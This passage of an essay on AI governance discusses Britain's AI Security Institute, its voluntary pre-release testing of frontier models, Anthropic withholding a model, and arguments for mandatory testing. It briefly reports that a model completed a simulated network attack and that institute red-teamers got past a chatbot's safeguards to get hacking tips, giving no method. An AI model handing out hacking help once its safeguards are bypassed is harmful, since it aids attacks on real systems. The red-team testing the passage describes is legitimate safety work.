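LeCun also thought AI was too primitive to regulate. He compared regulating the leading models to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them, and said that existing systems couldn't plan or really reason. This part of his objection no longer holds. In April 2026 AISI reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts.

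### What happened when Britain tried testing

AISI is a good test of whether independent checks work without legal force. It has about 100 staff and £360mn in government funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10mn this year. Ian Hogarth, whose ideas on AGI Thornhill took up in April 2023, chairs the British institute and sold his stake in Anthropic after joining it.

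The testing itself has gone well. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has examined. Its researchers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. They report the problems they find to the companies, which try to fix them. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

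But AISI has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell it how they train their best models. This makes it much more like Stanford's review board than the drug regulator in Véliz's comparison. It needs a company's permission to test a model, and if it finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the company but can't keep the model off the market.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without letting AISI test it first. According to TNW, the FT reporters Lucy Fisher and Murgia described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist, in line with the Trump administration.

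Anthropic's decision to withhold one model from AISI shows that a company can end the scrutiny whenever it likes, though it doesn't prove that the arrangement has collapsed. About a week before the news came out, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release. Anthropic was not known for indifference to safety. Its founders had left OpenAI as it became more commercial and set up a public-benefit corporation. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than the American centre. If he is right, a test by the American centre alone is a poor substitute.

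The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Thornhill had said much the same of the Bletchley Declaration. Newton-Rex wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. Mandatory testing would address the main weakness of the British system, and if the law covered only the most powerful models, it needn't burden the small companies LeCun worried about. Governments would still have to decide what to do about open models, because a test before release is the last chance to stop one.

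Britain would struggle to impose such a law alone. Parliament could ban untested models from the British market, but a company could launch elsewhere, and British banks and hospitals would go without tools that their foreign counterparts had. The EU has a much larger market, yet its cybersecurity agency needed months of talks to get access to Mythos 5 and still didn't have Mythos 5.1 in September. Washington can do far more, and in June 2026 it imposed temporary export restrictions that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's two leading models.

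Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think-tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He said that any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two more years was "unserious". His view may be too pessimistic, given that OpenAI was still cooperating, but it fits what Thornhill heard in Harris's speech in 2023. Collective governance of the most advanced models needs American consent, and Thornhill has yet to explain how other countries might get it.
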